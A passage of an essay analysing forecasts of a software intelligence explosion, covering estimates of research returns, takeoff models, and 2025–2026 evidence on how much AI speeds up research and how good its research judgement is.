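They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure of 1.2, which puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a modest change to any of them could reverse the result. The cut from 3 to 1.7 may well be too small if most past gains came from scale-dependent innovations like the Transformer.

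Kokotajlo and Lifland get an r of about 4 in one of their worked cases. They think that measuring how little compute new algorithms need to match old results misses the results that old algorithms could never reach with any amount of compute. Their analogy is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess engines. This is a fair criticism of the data, but it isn't enough to determine the right value of r.

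Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, are more pessimistic. They estimate that r is close to 1 before accounting for compute, and about a third of that afterwards. Past researchers had more and more chips to work with, so some of the progress that seems to come from their effort came from the chips. With r at one third, each doubling takes four times as long as the last, so if the first took a month, the third would take sixteen. Davidson and Houlden make the same kind of correction but lower r only from 4 to 3, partly because the number of experiments near the size of the largest models hasn't grown. Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about how large this correction should be.

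### Several years of progress in one

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gave a 65% chance of a software intelligence explosion, but it was not built to describe what happens after full automation. Davidson and Houlden's model starts at that point, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while the number of chips stays the same.

For the initial speed-up, they draw partly on Forethought's interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. When asked directly about this scenario, the five expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5x. When they instead estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, multiplying those estimates gave an average of 14x. Kokotajlo and Lifland's itemised estimate for an AI researcher was also far above their other estimates.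 People seem to overestimate when they multiply many separate gains, which is a reason to distrust the 5x estimate for a superhuman coder too.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2x to 32x for the speed-up in algorithmic progress, with a median of 8x. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. AI 2027's median forecast is roughly as fast as the fastest fifth of their simulations.

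These probabilities assume an elasticity of 1, so the model has no compute ceiling. In the earlier note, Davidson allowed for a ceiling and estimated a 10–40% chance that software improvements within a year would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, or about five years of progress at recent rates. Three years of progress in one year would require software to improve about six times as fast as it has recently, which is possible with a ceiling of 32x but barely possible with the 6x ceiling from manufacturing.

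Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI research deserves so much attention. They cite estimates that research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, and that most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. They expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They also argue that AI research requires such a broad range of skills that AI may automate many other jobs first. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that labs have strong incentives to automate their own work and plenty of data for it, and that coding was among the first jobs AI took on. Their reply is convincing for implementing experiments, but good data on choosing which experiments to run are much harder to get.

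## Whether AI lags at choosing and inventing research

AI seems to be behind people at deciding what to work on, though it is hard to say by how much. It does best at research where feedback is quick, and it is already far ahead of people at some tasks with a fixed goal. An AI that implements an experiment finds out quickly whether its code works, but it may take months to learn whether the experiment was worth running, and even then people can disagree.

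### Running other people's experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

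Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs won't speed up by anything like 52 times. Comparing the AI with a person is fairer because both start from the same code. But the human figure covers at most a day's work, and a person with a month might get much further.

Claude also copes with vaguer instructions. On the most open-ended coding problems that Anthropic's staff gave it, it succeeded without corrections 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The 76% is a rough figure, because another Claude judged success and the mix of problems changed over time. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about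 two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also studied early-2026 sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026.

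This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the test looked only at moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A second, equally good researcher would usually seem wiser at those moments too. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

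The two results allow a rough estimate for ordinary work. If a share p of a researcher's decisions are detours, then

Claude's share of wins = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This exceeds one half only if p is above 68%, so Claude's choices would be better overall only if researchers went astray at more than two thirds of their decisions. That is hard to believe of researchers who make progress.

A Claude judge may well favour ideas that sound like its own, but the second test suggests it wasn't badly biased, because it so rarely preferred the models' ideas there. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because the way moments were selected was equally unfair to the researchers both times. With 129 moments, a 13-point rise is probably more than luck would produce, but only slightly.

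### Judging whole proposals

Choosing a bad project can waste months, while a bad next step wastes an afternoon. Anthropic also has to choose between projects more often now, because its staff, working with Claude, generate far more ideas than the company can pursue.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, picking the higher-scored proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to guessing,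 although both were among the best models at working as agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from chance to nearly the researchers' level. The human score also needs caution, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. Agreement rose to 68% after they held discussions and dropped the judgements they felt less sure of, and to 77% when only large differences in score were kept. The benchmark therefore covers the cases where human taste is most consistent. On ordinary pairs of proposals, researchers may share too little taste for it to be a standard that AI could lag behind.

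Models that agree with experts can also be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, instead asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models were quite bad at it, but the team suspects citations are a flawed measure of a project's value.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether humans and language models could tell which of two competing ideas from published papers had done better on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained for the task, with access to related papers, was right 64.4% of the time, although ordinary models did no better than chance. Published papers leave out most of the hopeless ideas, which makes the choice harder than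 the one a lab faces. Researchers at a leading lab can also draw on years of unpublished failures. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that humans have a good deal of research taste, as people who say that AI lacks it usually assume.

### A project from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. A score of 0% meant performing only as well as the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

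The agents put in perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the comparison reflects what a lab can buy more than it reflects skill. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This matters a great deal, because agents with a reliable score can try idea after idea and keep whatever raises it, even if they judge poorly which ideas will work. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that search hard for a high score on small models will find methods that suit small models, a problem researchers also have with small experiments.

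### Can AI have new ideas?

The best-known controlled test of AI's research ideas is more than two years old. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 experts to write research ideas about language models and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' 4.84. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct.

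Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed this up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, then asked reviewers to score the resulting papers. Scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. The AI had been good at writing ideas that sounded new to experts. The same problem could affect *TASTE*, which relies on experts' opinions of proposals.

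Later systems test their own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues had models propose changes to training methods, ran the experiments automatically and fed the results back to the models. Within ten rounds, this search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a target level from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. When the team used reinforcement learning to make a model better at proposing ideas, its average idea improved but its best ones didn't, because it settled on a few simple changes.

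AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, works in a similar way. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which dated from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

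Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has long doubted that discoveries like these amount to full creativity. DeepMind's AlphaGo found brilliant moves in Go, but Hassabis points out that it could not have invented a game as good as Go. He has also asked whether an AI that knew only the physics of around 1900 could come up with relativity.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, explains in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) why he expects AI to lag at coming up with new ideas. Labs train models to give answers that people already know to be right, then test them on more questions of the same kind. Wolf thinks this produces excellent students, but that scientific breakthroughs usually start with a question that goes against what everyone believes, as when Copernicus proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun. He adds that he got top marks throughout his education but turned out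 to be a mediocre researcher.

Since then AI has produced results that even an excellent student could not, so it is no longer plausible that AI can only rearrange what it has read. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in a plane. In July Terence Tao explained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the AI model Fable had helped to find. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

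But in each case people had posed the question long before, and mathematicians can check the answer. Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. So these results don't answer a narrower version of Wolf's argument, that AI may be unable to find questions worth asking. This matters less for AI research than for physics, because the main question is already clear, which is how to get more capability from the same compute. Checking an answer is harder than finding the question, and harder than checking a proof, because a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

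Much everyday research also has no score, and AI still does worse there. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to notice when their own ideas were mediocre. Epoch AI doesn't train leading models, so its tasks are closer to interpreting results than to designing new algorithms.

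### How fast whole labs are moving

Anthropic now also tracks how much of its own research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was.

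In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone. The rise is striking even if Claude overstates its own contribution. But the lab would be only 1.35 times as fast if the 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before.

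Anthropic's other figures are smaller the more directly they measure actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October, code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at less than 2 times. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above 2 plausible.

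Staff reports may be unreliable because people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, programmers from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, though the result was also compatible with no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance to give up AI was also making the experiment less reliable. Models have improved a great deal since then.

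METR's assessment of Anthropic in November avoids this problem by measuring the models themselves. It uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, an interpretation that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes is still possible with public models alone.

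The estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

As Lorica notes, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI is best at these tasks, and labs can most easily train it to do them. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at such tasks but much more slowly at choosing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for a shortage of good ideas or what it found.

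*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some components. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The lab's capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment. Yet according to The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

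A lab can use AI for much of its work without getting faster overall, but then AI is hardly a major factor in its gains. Perhaps things changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. The report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. It also shows that a lab can hand most of its coding to AI with little change in its pace.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's goals of building an AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two months after the first deadline, averaged 65% in Epoch AI's tests, measured against the standard for employees. That might be good enough for an intern, who usually works on a problem someone else has chosen. The 2028 goal is much more demanding because a fully automated researcher would also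 have to choose the problem.
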